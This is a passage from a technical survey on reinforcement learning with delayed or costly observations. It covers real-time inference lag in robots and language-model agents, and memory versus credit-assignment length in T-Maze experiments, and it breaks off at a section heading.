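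Every observation thus resets the problem to a single known state. Between two observations nothing new arrives, so an agent that sees state $s$ can plan its whole sequence of actions in advance and follow it until the next observation. Ryabchenko and Mou use this to replace the growing augmented states with a choice among action sequences $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$. If $T$ is the number of actions up to and including the one that triggers the next observation, the value of a sequence is

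$$K(s, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{T} \gamma^{h-1}\, r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^{T}\, V(s_{T+1})\Big]$$

In the two-sided world with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for both answers, the best sequence repeats the last seen side. Its average discounted reward before the next observation is 2.96, and the average of $\gamma^T$ is 0.643. The value just after an observation therefore satisfies $V = 2.96 + 0.643\,V$, which gives $V = 8.30$. An agent that sees every state has a value of 10, and one that guesses blindly averages 5.

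There are infinitely many action sequences, so learning the value of each one separately is impossible. Ryabchenko and Mou assume a linear MDP, in which $f$ known features of each state and action determine the rewards and transition probabilities linearly. Every finite MDP fits this description with $f = SA$. The value of any action sequence is then also linear, in $2f$ features. For $K$ episodes that continue after each step with probability $\gamma$, their algorithm has regret of order

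$$\sqrt{\frac{f^3 K}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

which matches a known rate for linear MDPs where the agent sees every state.

As under a constant delay, this regret is measured against the best policy that faces the same observation probabilities, so it leaves out the gap to an agent that sees every state. The bound also assumes that the algorithm already knows the features of action sequences very accurately. Learning them this accurately takes a number of exploratory samples that grows with $K^2$, and the regret doesn't include any reward lost while collecting them. Finally, the analysis assumes that the algorithm can find the best of infinitely many action sequences at each observation.

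In their simulations, Ryabchenko and Mou gave the algorithm the exact features and let it choose among 1,012 action sequences, each a short run of one action followed by a repeating pattern. Both test environments had two actions and six states in a row. The probability of observing the next state was the same for both actions, and the simulations used values from 0.05 to 0.5.

In RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration, the agent starts at one end next to a small reward and must swim against a current to reach a large one at the other end. The best policy is always to swim right, so it doesn't depend on the current state. The algorithm found this policy at every observation probability, and faster when observations were rarer. Ryabchenko and Mou attribute this to the longer action sequences, which carried the agent further upstream before it reconsidered.

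In RiverBalance, the paper's own variant, the reward lies in the middle and the current pulls the agent away from it. The agent has to keep correcting its position, and more frequent observations gave a higher average reward. Each curve averages only five runs, but the contrast fits the theory that rare observations lower the achievable reward only when the best action depends on the state.

### Paying to look

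Sometimes the agent can observe the state whenever it wants, but each observation reduces its reward. Ryabchenko and Mou's model covers this case by splitting every action into two versions, one without an observation ($\beta = 0$) and one with an observation and the reduced reward ($\beta = 1$).

In the two-sided world, suppose a look costs 0.2 and immediately shows the current side. An agent that looks every $m$ steps earns the average accuracy at ages 0 to $m-1$, minus $0.2/m$:

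| Steps between looks | Average accuracy | Cost per step | Net reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Never looks | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Looking every second step is best. Compared with looking at every step, it saves 0.1 per step and loses only 0.05 in accuracy. Below a price of 0.1 the agent should look at every step, and above 0.26 it should wait at least three steps between looks. The advantage of one look over a coin toss, summed over all later steps, is $\frac12(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = 2.5$ points, so at a price of 2.5 or more the agent should never look.

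Reisinger and Tam (2022), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, add the restriction that the agent can change its action only when it looks. A patient, for example, stays on the same treatment until the next appointment. The augmented state then needs only the last seen state $s$, the current action $a$ and the number of steps $n$ since the look, so the number of augmented states grows in proportion to the longest gap instead of exponentially. Let $P_a^n(s' \mid s)$ be the chance of going from $s$ to $s'$ in $n$ steps under action $a$, and $c$ the price of a look. The value is the larger of two options:

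$$V(n,s,a) = \max\Big\{ \sum_{s'} P_a^n(s' \mid s)\, r(s',a) + \gamma V(n+1,s,a),\;\; -c + \sum_{s'} P_a^n(s' \mid s) \max_{a'}\big[r(s',a') + \gamma V(1,s',a')\big] \Big\}$$

The left option continues without looking, and the right one pays, sees the state and picks a new action.

They solve this equation exactly for a small maintenance problem. A machine has two states, and a setting earns 1 per step while it matches the state. Under a fixed setting, the match survives each step with probability $p$, and once lost it does not return until the operator changes the setting. The chance of a match after $n$ steps is $p^n$. This falls toward 0, whereas accuracy in the two-sided world never drops below ½. With $p = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a price of 0.2 per inspection, their formula gives a value of 8.00 for inspecting at every step, 8.53 for every second step and 8.40 for every third.

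An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute such a schedule in advance. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) had an agent learn a policy and a state estimator together, with observation costs subtracted from its return. During training, the agent came to measure less and rely more on its own estimates, and it learned about as fast as standard methods. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) found a better policy than an existing method did, using fewer measurements. They list materials design, medicine, and deep-sea and planetary exploration as areas where measuring the state can be expensive.

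Making an observation can also mean giving up a more useful action. But *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* notes that in chronic care, the agent may do better to order a laboratory test or set up home monitoring than to change a treatment whose effect it can't yet see.

### Sparse observations and sparse rewards

Rare observations can look like rare rewards, since in both cases the agent goes many steps without a signal. Ryabchenko and Mou distinguish their problem from goal-reaching tasks, where the agent usually sees every state and only the reward for success is rare.

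In the 20-step game that gives its total reward only at the end, an agent that has learned to name the side it sees still earns 1 per step. An agent that knows this rule from the start but sees the side on only one step in five, at random, earns 0.778 per step. More frequent rewards would help this second agent only if they revealed the current side, in which case they would serve as observations.

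## When an agent has to act on stale information

In the two-sided world, the agent could not change the five-step delay set by the rules. Real agents can often avoid acting on stale information. They are forced to do so only if four conditions all hold: the world changes while the agent senses, computes or transmits; the total lag is longer than the time between decisions; waiting doesn't help; and a fresher reading is impractical or impossible to get.

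### The world has to change in the meantime

In chess, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, so every move is based on the current state. Only the reward is delayed. Liotet recounts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, took more than 30 seconds to compute its first move. This used some of its time for the game, but the board did not change, and it had plenty of time left.

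The same delay can leave a robot with stale information in one task and current information in another. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up objects that move at up to 1 metre per second. Their model needs 0.226 seconds to choose its next movements, and an object moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 11 centimetres in that time. If the object lies still, an image from 0.226 seconds ago still shows where it is.

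Change during the delay does no harm if the agent can predict it, as in the deterministic worlds above. Liotet cites an estimate that motion signals take about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the higher visual areas of the brain. People can still catch a ball because its flight is easy to predict that far ahead.

### Turning milliseconds into steps

Lag can build up in the sensor, in the computation of the action (inference), and in the motors or other hardware that carries the action out. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* adds the three together, as one can with observation and action delays. If the total lag is $\delta$ and the time between decisions is $\Delta t$, the agent is about $\delta / \Delta t$ steps behind.

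A controller that makes 50 decisions per second has 20 milliseconds between them. If its camera takes 30 milliseconds, its model 50 and its motors 20, the total lag is 100 milliseconds, or 5 steps. A thermostat that decides once a minute with the same lag is 1/600 of a step behind, and the room's temperature hardly changes in that time.

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists estimated lags for one such model, π0, at 50 decisions per second:

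| Where the model runs | Lag in milliseconds | Whole steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter chip beside the robot | 3.2 | 0 |
| Datacenter chip over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Datacenter chip over 5G | 27.8 | 1 |
| Consumer graphics card beside the robot | 31.1 | 1 |
| Small computer on the robot | 52.6 | 2 |
| Datacenter chip over 4G | 73.0 | 3 |
| Slow cloud server over 4G | 273.4 | 13 |

Running the model on a fast chip over a good wireless link gives a shorter lag than running it on a small onboard computer, but a poor link makes the lag much longer. These figures are calculated from how fast the hardware could run, and measured lags tend to be longer. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, report that the first stage of π0 alone takes 46 milliseconds on the same consumer card. The table also leaves out delays from the camera and the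 motors. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) likewise excludes sensing time from its definition of delay, and still calls a lag below one step "practically unattainable".

Published systems often act on observations about six steps old, though they run at different speeds. Black and colleagues measured a delay of 97 milliseconds from their model plus 10 to 20 from a local network, at 50 decisions per second. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) reports 170 milliseconds at 30 decisions per second, and Xie and colleagues report 226 milliseconds at 25 per second.

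Longer steps reduce the number of steps in the delay but don't make the information fresher. Suppose a step in the two-sided world lasts 20 milliseconds and the lag is 100 milliseconds. An agent that answers at every step bases each answer on the side from five steps earlier and is right with probability 0.66. If it answers only every 100 milliseconds, it is one decision behind, but each answer stays in force for five steps. The side it is based on is then between five and nine steps old, and accuracy drops to 0.61.

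### Doing nothing is also an action

If observations always arrive five steps late, an agent that waits to see the current state will receive it after the environment has moved on by five steps, so waiting helps only if the environment stops changing in the meantime.

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) adds a default behaviour to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards of the decision problem. This behaviour takes over whenever the agent has no action ready. In Snake, for example, the snake keeps moving in its current direction, and in Tetris the piece keeps falling. Battles in Pokémon Blue let the player take as long as they like, so a slow player finishes later but doesn't lose the game by thinking.

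Some robots can wait safely. Black and colleagues used two arms under position control, where a motor holds the last position it received. Pausing between movements is then reasonable, and many systems do it. On six household jobs, such as folding shirts and making a bed, the robot that paused often reached about the same final score as one that kept moving. But it was slower, and its average progress per unit of time fell steadily as the researchers added 100 and then 200 milliseconds of lag. The pauses lowered the final score most on the task of lighting a candle with a match, which the robot could not retry.

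Their simulated tasks, which include throwing, catching and balancing, use force control instead. A command sets a force, not a position, so there is no command for "stay where you are". Without a new command, a limb keeps swinging or falls.

### The price of a fresher reading

An agent that can look again before acting doesn't need to use an old reading. The earlier analysis of paid observations covers when looking again is worthwhile. A robot may need a faster chip, a better network or a smaller, less accurate perception model to get a new reading before it acts.

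Sometimes an agent cannot fully make up for the delay. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (Aristodemou, Omid and colleagues, 2026) studies satellites in low orbit that transmit directly to phones. To aim its signal, a satellite has to know how radio waves currently travel between it and each phone, which it estimates from test signals the phones send. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometres per second, so the radio conditions change before the test signal arrives.

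When a phone sends a test signal every $\Delta T$ seconds to a satellite at distance $D$, the delay in steps is $D/(c\,\Delta T)$, rounded up, where $c$ is the speed of light. If the satellite is 600 kilometres away and the phone sends a test signal every half millisecond, the delay is 4 steps, because the signal takes 2 milliseconds to arrive. A mast 3 kilometres from the phone gets the same signal after 10 microseconds, while it is still current. Satellites that transmit together also have to exchange information, so Aristodemou and colleagues add the longest delay between satellites to the longest delay to any phone. They then give the learner the augmented state.

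In communication networks, lag can come from the routes data takes rather than the distance it travels. Liotet's examples are congestion control, where data packets from different sources take different paths, and trading, where the same news reaches different places at different times. Traders who get the news earlier profit at the expense of those who act on older prices. Traders who wait for better information still own portfolios whose value changes while they wait.

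Old information is still useful when nothing newer exists. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) study teams of agents whose messages arrive late, comparing a late message both with no message and with the same message on time. In the two-sided world, a message five steps old raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.66, a gain that an agent would lose by discarding stale messages. The same message on time would have raised accuracy to 1.00.

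### Real-time reinforcement learning

When the lag comes from the agent's own computation, the choice of model determines how stale its information is. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two ways for an agent and its environment to interact. In turn-based interaction, the environment pauses while the agent chooses, so the action $a_t$ applies to the state $s_t$ for which the agent chose it. In real-time interaction, the state and the action advance together:

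$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

While the agent computes $a_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, so the action takes effect there. The policy's input $(s_t, a_t)$ is the augmented state for a one-step delay, and Ramstedt and Pal note that acting in real time this way is equivalent to acting with a one-step delay.

In "Real-Time Reinforcement Learning" (2019), Ramstedt and Pal ran soft actor-critic on simulated locomotion tasks, first with the simulation paused while the agent chose each action and then in real time. Returns were lower in real time, which they attribute to how the algorithm learns. In real time, a new action affects neither the next state nor the immediate reward. It changes only the action part of the next augmented state, which combines the environment's state with the previously chosen action. The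 learner therefore needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its effect. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so missing information can explain little of the loss.

#### Why a larger model can act worse

Riemer and colleagues consider models that take many steps to choose one action. They split the regret into three parts:

$$\text{regret} = \text{regret from learning} + \text{regret from inaction} + \text{regret from delay}$$

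Regret from inaction is the reward the agent loses while the default behaviour is in control. A model that takes five steps to compute each action, and computes one action at a time, controls only one step in five. This loss persists however well the model has learned.

More computers can remove it. If five copies of the model start one step apart, one of them finishes at every step. The number of copies has to grow in proportion to the inference time. Each action still rests on a state from five steps earlier, however, so the regret from delay remains. In the worst case, it grows with the number of decisions multiplied by

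$$1 - p^{k}$$

where $k$ is the inference time in steps and $p$ measures how predictable the world is. For each state and action, take the probability of the most likely next state; $p$ is the smallest of these. In a deterministic world $p = 1$ and the term is zero. In the two-sided world $p = 0.9$, and for five steps the term is 0.41, the chance that the side flips at least once. The actual loss of accuracy there is 0.34, because a second flip undoes the first.

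The experiments ran Game Boy and Atari games at normal speed, about 60 frames per second, with no button pressed by default. In Tetris, no model with a million or more parameters played better than random when it computed one action at a time. Staggered copies of a model earned much more reward, even with a billion parameters. On Atari, large models couldn't sustain human-level play in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, even with staggered copies. In Krull, which is more predictable, they beat human scores under considerable delay. Every copy had its own processor core, so the experiments only show what is possible with ample hardware.

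Whether a faster model or a more accurate one does better depends on how quickly the world changes. Suppose a small model recognises the side correctly 90% of the time and takes one step, while a large model always recognises it correctly but takes five. Each answers from its newest reading alone. In the two-sided world, where the side flips with probability 0.1 per step, the small model's answer is right with probability 0.82 and the large model's with probability 0.66. If the flip probability is 0.01 instead, these become 0.89 and 0.95.

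A different network design can shorten the lag without shrinking the model. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the layers of a network in parallel and adds skip connections, which carry new input past some of the layers. In most test environments, these agents did about as well as agents without delay, but in more complex ones the skip connections weren't always enough to make up for the delay.

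### Robots that compute while they move

Most vision-language-action models produce a chunk, a sequence of future actions, each time they run. While computing the next chunk, a robot can stand still or keep executing the old one (asynchronous inference). *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes both modes for a model that takes 80 milliseconds to run on a consumer graphics card. *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot system, uses asynchronous inference and can run the model on the robot's own laptop or on a remote server.

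Asynchronous inference removes the pause, but *FutureRTC* (2026) points out that the new actions still come from observations that are stale before the robot executes them. The lag is only the minimum age of the image an action is based on. With a lag of 6 steps, the robot skips the first 6 actions of a new chunk because they are for moments that have already passed. If it then executes 25 actions before switching to the next chunk, the image is between 6 and 30 steps old when those actions are executed.

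Agouzoul measured the loss on two simulated benchmarks. The first, Kinetix, consists of physics tasks with fast-moving bodies. At a lag of 8 steps, plain asynchronous execution solved less than 40% of the tasks. A method that adds a small second network, which reads the newest observation at every step and corrects the large model's action, solved over 90%. Because the second network is small, a robot can use newer observations with little extra compute.

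The other benchmark, LIBERO, has an arm handle objects on a table. Success under plain asynchronous execution fell from about 61% without lag to between 10% and 12% at a lag of 20 steps. The objects mostly lie still until the arm touches them, so much of what changes after the camera takes an image is the arm's own position. The robot could in principle work out that movement from the commands it has already sent. One method gives the model the arm's future position, and in its better versions success stayed around 55% up to 20 steps. Agouzoul took those positions from recorded demonstrations, which a robot at work wouldn't have, and treats the result as an upper limit.

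Moving objects make the task much harder. On Xie and colleagues' simulated benchmark, their model succeeded in 47% of trials, compared with 14% for the best of nine earlier methods. With a slower image encoder, their model's time per chunk rose from 0.226 to 0.523 seconds and its success rate fell to 29%.

Old images may not explain all of that drop. A chunk held 20 actions, and the slower version was about 13 steps behind, so only 7 actions were still usable when a chunk arrived. The next chunk took another 13 steps, so the robot ran out of actions while it waited. When the researchers added delay to the faster version, its success rate didn't change until the lag exceeded about 10 steps and it also began running out of actions. The objects' motion was apparently predictable enough for the model to aim ahead. Its lowest success rate in any category of trials was 26.5%, when objects were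 pushed unexpectedly.

### Language-model agents

Most environments for language-model agents don't change while the model writes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) includes coding and most computer use in this group. A coding agent that gets one reward when the tests pass is in much the same position as a chess player, because it sees the current state but gets its reward late.

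If only the agent can change a file, it can work out the current text exactly from what it read an hour ago and its own edits since, as with an augmented state in a deterministic world. If a colleague, another agent or an automatic formatter may have changed the file, the agent can usually read it again using only a few tokens, so it doesn't have to act on the old version. A flight price is harder to keep current because it can change between the agent's last check and its purchase. The agent can deal with this by placing an order that goes through only at the price it saw.

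Benchmarks differ in whether time passes while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for building test environments, contrasts two benchmarks. In VendingBench, where an agent runs a simulated vending business, time advances only when the agent acts, and all new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning. In Gaia2, time runs continuously. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

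*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of thinking time in three games, including Snake. To make the results independent of hardware, the game advances one step each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens. An agent that reasoned at length before committing to a plan scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, the snake moved while the agent was reasoning, so its plan was out of date and steered the snake into a wall. A fast agent that reasoned little kept its score under time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Running both at once, so that the fast agent could read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, gave 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.58 with 4,000.

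Schneider and colleagues call reasoning from an outdated observation the "stale state problem". They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. A version trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when the time per step shrank from 400 tokens to 50. They then made three changes, one after the other. These are the scores on Snake tasks of the kind used in training:

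| Training | 200 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Game runs in real time | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| New observations also arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Speed also increases gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Giving the model new observations while it reasons keeps its information more current with almost no overhead. This helped a lot at 200 tokens per step, but at 50 tokens it helped little until gradual training was added, perhaps because the model had too few tokens left to use them.

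Thinking time can reduce reward even when no information goes stale. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a simple learning agent tasks with deadlines and five levels of deliberation, where slower levels were more accurate. An agent trained as if thinking took no time chose the slowest level in 94% of tasks. When thinking did take time, it missed 79% of its deadlines and succeeded in 16% of the tasks. An agent trained to account for thinking time missed no deadlines and succeeded in 47%. The tasks didn't change while the agents deliberated, so a fresher observation wouldn't have helped the slow one.

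## Memory length and credit-assignment length

An agent that learns the state late has to remember the actions it has taken since, while an agent that gets its reward late has to connect that reward with something it did much earlier. Both tasks link events that are far apart in time, and researchers have tried Transformers on both. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind language models, and it can draw directly on every earlier step in its input. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) asked whether Transformers improve memory, credit assignment or both. They first defined how much of each a task requires.

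### How far back the agent has to look

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and earns reward $r$. Let $h$ be its full history up to then, meaning all its observations and earlier actions, and let $h^{(n)}$ be the part that covers only the newest $n$ observations. The reward memory length $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the smallest $n$ for which the recent part predicts the reward as well as the full history does:

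$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid h^{(n)}, a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid h, a\,] \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and action } a$$

The transition memory length $m_{\text{transit}}$ is the same quantity for the next observation. In an MDP, both are at most 1.

The policy memory length $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$ is the number of recent observations on which the policy's choices really depend. It can be much shorter than the policy's input. The value memory length $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$ is the number needed to predict the return. For the optimal policy with the shortest memory, Ni and colleagues prove that

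$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{transit}})$$

The left inequality holds because an agent can always pick the action with the highest value. If the value depended on less history than $\pi^*$ does, this rule would give an equally good policy with a shorter memory, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$.

The right inequality follows from writing the value as a sum of future rewards. The past can affect this sum only through the rewards, the transitions and the policy's later choices. The next choice comes one step later, so it reaches back only $l_{\text{mem}}-1$ steps from the present. The value memory length is therefore at most the largest of $m_{\text{reward}}$, $m_{\text{transit}}$ and $l_{\text{mem}}-1$. It is also at least $l_{\text{mem}}$, so the largest of the three must be $m_{\text{reward}}$ or $m_{\text{transit}}$.

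The theorem is useful because one can often work out the memory in rewards and transitions from a task's description, without knowing the best policy. But the bound can be far too high. In one benchmark task, the agent earns a reward for repeating the first observation of an episode that can last up to 831 steps. The reward depends on step 1 throughout, but the policy needs a memory of only 2 because it can copy its own previous answer.

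### How long a better action takes to show

Credit-assignment length looks forward instead. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows $\pi$. The credit-assignment length of that history is the smallest $n$ at which some best action $a^*$ pulls ahead of every action that isn't best:

$$c(h;\pi) = \min\{\, n : G_n^\pi(h,a^*) > G_n^\pi(h,a') \ \text{ for every } a' \text{ that is not best} \,\}$$

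A policy's length is the largest length over all histories the policy can reach, and a task's length is the smallest length over its optimal policies.

In the 30-state row with a reward only at the right end, the first move doesn't affect the rewards until the end of the episode, so the credit length is about 30. The memory length is 0, because the best policy is to go right regardless of the observation. In the two-sided world without delay, the correct answer immediately brings a higher reward, so the credit length is 1.

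Credit-assignment length corresponds to the number of one-step TD updates needed to carry information about a reward back to the action that led to it. This is why the value estimate of the first state in the earlier 20-state chain did not change until episode 20.

### Late rewards, late states and late actions

Ni and colleagues list the lengths for several abstract problems. These are the rows that concern delay, for episodes of $T$ steps:

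| Problem | Policy memory | Reward memory | Transition memory | Credit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP without delay | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to $T$ |
| Rewards $n$ steps late | 0 to 1 | $n$ | 0 to 1 | $n$ to $T$ |
| Step rewards paid as one total at the end | 0 to 1 | $T$ | 0 to 1 | $T$ |
| Actions $n$ steps late | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ to $T$ |
| Observations $n$ steps late | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ | 0 to $T$ |

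Some entries are off by one, depending on whether the current step counts. The 0 in the last row should be 1, the smallest value the definition allows.

The theorem's bound is loose when rewards are late. In the two-sided game with rewards five steps late, the return from any step includes five rewards for earlier answers, so predicting it takes the last six sides. The policy needs only the current side, because the agent can no longer change those five rewards and they add the same amount to the return of every option. The credit length is 6, because the first five rewards after an answer are for earlier answers.

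When observations are delayed, the policy needs the augmented state, so its memory has to grow with the delay. The credit-assignment length doesn't have to grow, because the action still changes the world and earns its reward immediately, even though the agent observes the results later.

An action delay of $n$ steps makes both the memory length and the credit-assignment length long. The agent has to remember the actions that haven't taken effect yet, and its newest action can't affect any reward for $n$ steps. Yet as a control problem, an action delay is equivalent to an observation delay of the same length. Ni and colleagues write both with the same transition formula, $P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_{t-n})$, because in both cases the next state the agent sees follows from an action it chose $n$ steps earlier.

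The difference in credit length comes from when one counts the reward, a choice that doesn't affect the best achievable return. Under an observation delay, counting the reward at the step where the agent acts allows a credit length of 1. Counting it when the state arrives, as Chen and colleagues do for convenience, makes the credit length at least $n$ here too. This fits the finding of Sintes and colleagues that one-step TD learning behaves the same under an action delay as under an observation delay with late rewards.

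Neither memory length nor credit-assignment length measures how much reward an agent loses because of a delay. In the two-sided world, a five-step observation delay lowers accuracy to 0.66, but all the memory lengths stay at 1. The credit-assignment length also stays at 1 if rewards are counted when the agent earns them. The table's $n$ applies to worlds where the agent's actions change the state.

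### Moving the cue by one step

Many benchmarks mix memory and credit-assignment requirements, so Ni and colleagues built two tasks that separate them. Both use a T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a goal on one side. A cue at the opposite end of the corridor shows which side.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the cue. It earns a reward of 1 if it walks right for $T-1$ steps and then turns the correct way. It receives a penalty of $1/(T-1)$ at each step where it is behind schedule. This penalty makes the credit length 1, because a wrong move is penalized immediately. The memory length is $T$. The best policy earns 1, and the best policy without memory walks to the junction, guesses and earns 0.5 on average.

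In the Active T-Maze, the cue lies one step to the left of the start, and the schedule allows for the detour. The agent still has to remember the cue for almost the whole episode, so the memory length barely changes, but the credit length rises from 1 to $T$. An agent that goes right immediately receives no penalty and reaches the junction on time, but it has to guess there, so its mistake affects only the final reward. The detour also brings no benefit until the agent uses the cue at the junction, and it can learn to use the cue only from episodes in which it made the detour.

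Ni and colleagues trained agents on both mazes with a form of TD learning, using either a Transformer or an LSTM, the recurrent network that RUDDER also uses. The agents' input covered the whole episode. In the Passive T-Maze, the Transformer agents solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, with ten training runs at each. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than an agent that guesses at the junction. Either network should therefore be able to remember the actions taken since the last observed state at the delays of 1 to 63 steps in Liotet's survey.

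In the Active T-Maze, both the LSTM and the Transformer failed at a length of 250. Poor memory can't explain the Transformer's failure, since it had remembered the cue for six times as long in the passive version. An inability to reach the junction can't explain it either, since the Transformer's average return stayed above 0. At lengths around 100, Transformers did better than LSTMs, and adding a second layer to the Transformers improved them further. Four layers did no better than two, and Transformers of every depth failed in the long corridors.

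### The same test with images

Two further tasks repeat the contrast in small grid worlds that the agent sees as images. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for immediate rewards and finally has to choose which of three squares has the same colour. The memory length was up to 1,000 steps and the credit length at most 18. At memory lengths above 120, transformer agents did slightly better than LSTM agents, but their success rate stayed close to one third, the rate of guessing. They did collect many more apples. A longer middle phase contains more apples, so the final bonus makes up less of the total reward, which makes the colour harder to learn.

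In Key-to-Door, the agent can pick up a key, then collect apples, and finally open a door, but only if it has the key. There is only one door, so the policy needs little memory, but the reward for picking up the key comes only at the end. Both kinds of agent had low success rates at a credit length of 250.

Transformers did not outperform LSTMs on every memory task either. They needed more data than LSTMs in most tasks with simulated robots that had either their positions or their velocities hidden, where remembering a few recent observations is enough.

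### What the two lengths leave out

Ni and colleagues point out that credit-assignment length ignores noise in the rewards along the way. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows why this matters with two versions of Key-to-Door that have the same credit-assignment length. The apple rewards vary little in one version, but in the other they vary so much that even an agent that collects the apples well gets very different returns from one episode to the next, which obscures the key's effect on the return. *Look Back* (2026) includes this difficulty in its tests by placing random distractor rewards between the key and the door.

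Memory length likewise doesn't measure how much the agent has to remember. An agent recalling a cue from 1,500 steps ago may need to remember only "left" or "right", whereas a robot with an observation delay of ten steps may need to remember ten exact motor commands. The experiments also used small networks, with 128 hidden units and at most four layers, and only model-free agents that learned by TD from their own experience.

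Both lengths are also hard to compute for a given task. The computation needed to find the credit-assignment length grows with the square of the episode length, while the computation for the memory length can grow exponentially. Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for existing benchmarks.

### Later results

Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) later extended the memory result much further in *AMAGO*, solving the Passive T-Maze at 10,000 steps, the limit set by their graphics card's memory. A random wrong step in a corridor that long ruins the attempt before the agent can use its memory, so they had to keep exploration low in the middle of the corridor. Their Transformer did not significantly improve results on the Active T-Maze.

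A Transformer can normally remember only what is in its input. *Decision Titan* (2026) tested a standard model with a 5-step input window in a T-Maze that required it to remember something for 6 steps, and the model failed. A version with added long-term memory succeeded.

A long memory length doesn't always require a long window. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose which stored observation to discard at each step. The agent then needs to store only two observations in the Passive T-Maze, the cue and the current one, however long the corridor is. They trained agents in a corridor of 16 steps and tested them in a corridor of a million steps.

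The credit-assignment result has held up less completely, and it was limited to TD learning from the start. *Decision Transformer* (2021) had already trained a Transformer without TD learning, to predict actions from recorded episodes and the returns that followed. On Key-to-Door, with data from random play, this approach worked, while a TD method did poorly.

The failure of recurrent networks at long credit lengths was also partly a training problem. Luo, Tu and colleagues found in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate* that small changes to a recurrent network's weights add up over a long sequence and make its output unstable, so they trained the recurrent part with a lower learning rate than the rest of the agent. On Key-to-Door, their agent succeeded almost every time at credit lengths of 60 and 120, as the Transformer had, and beat the Transformer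 at 250 and 500.

Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, tested the T-Mazes again with corridors of 200 to 600 steps. Their agent turns each step into a list of numbers, and its memory is the running total of these lists. This suits tasks where a fixed hidden fact, such as the correct side, doesn't depend on the order of events. The running total worked at every length in both mazes. The Transformer earned less in the active maze than in the passive one. In the active maze, the LSTM kept up with the running total to 400 steps but declined at 600.

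These results don't directly contradict the failure at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues list 4,000 episodes for the Active T-Maze, while Hwang and colleagues trained for 80,000. They also gave the agent its coordinates, changed the penalty and blocked any move towards the junction on the first step. Each value they report is the better of two runs. The different outcome suggests that the limit near 250 steps depended on the training set-up as well as the network.

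Studies still disagree about which network types handle memory tasks best. In *RLBenchNet* (2025), LSTMs did no better than random play on the hardest memory tasks, while two types of Transformer and a newer recurrent network solved them. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in a T-Maze with many corridors, where they had to replace old memories with new ones. An LSTM succeeded in most settings, but one of the Transformer types that did well in *RLBenchNet* often failed, even when its input covered the whole episode. The same Transformer did well on another task with regular rewards and penalties, so the paper suggests that sparse rewards made its training unstable.

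## Why sparse-reward methods do not make up for stale information

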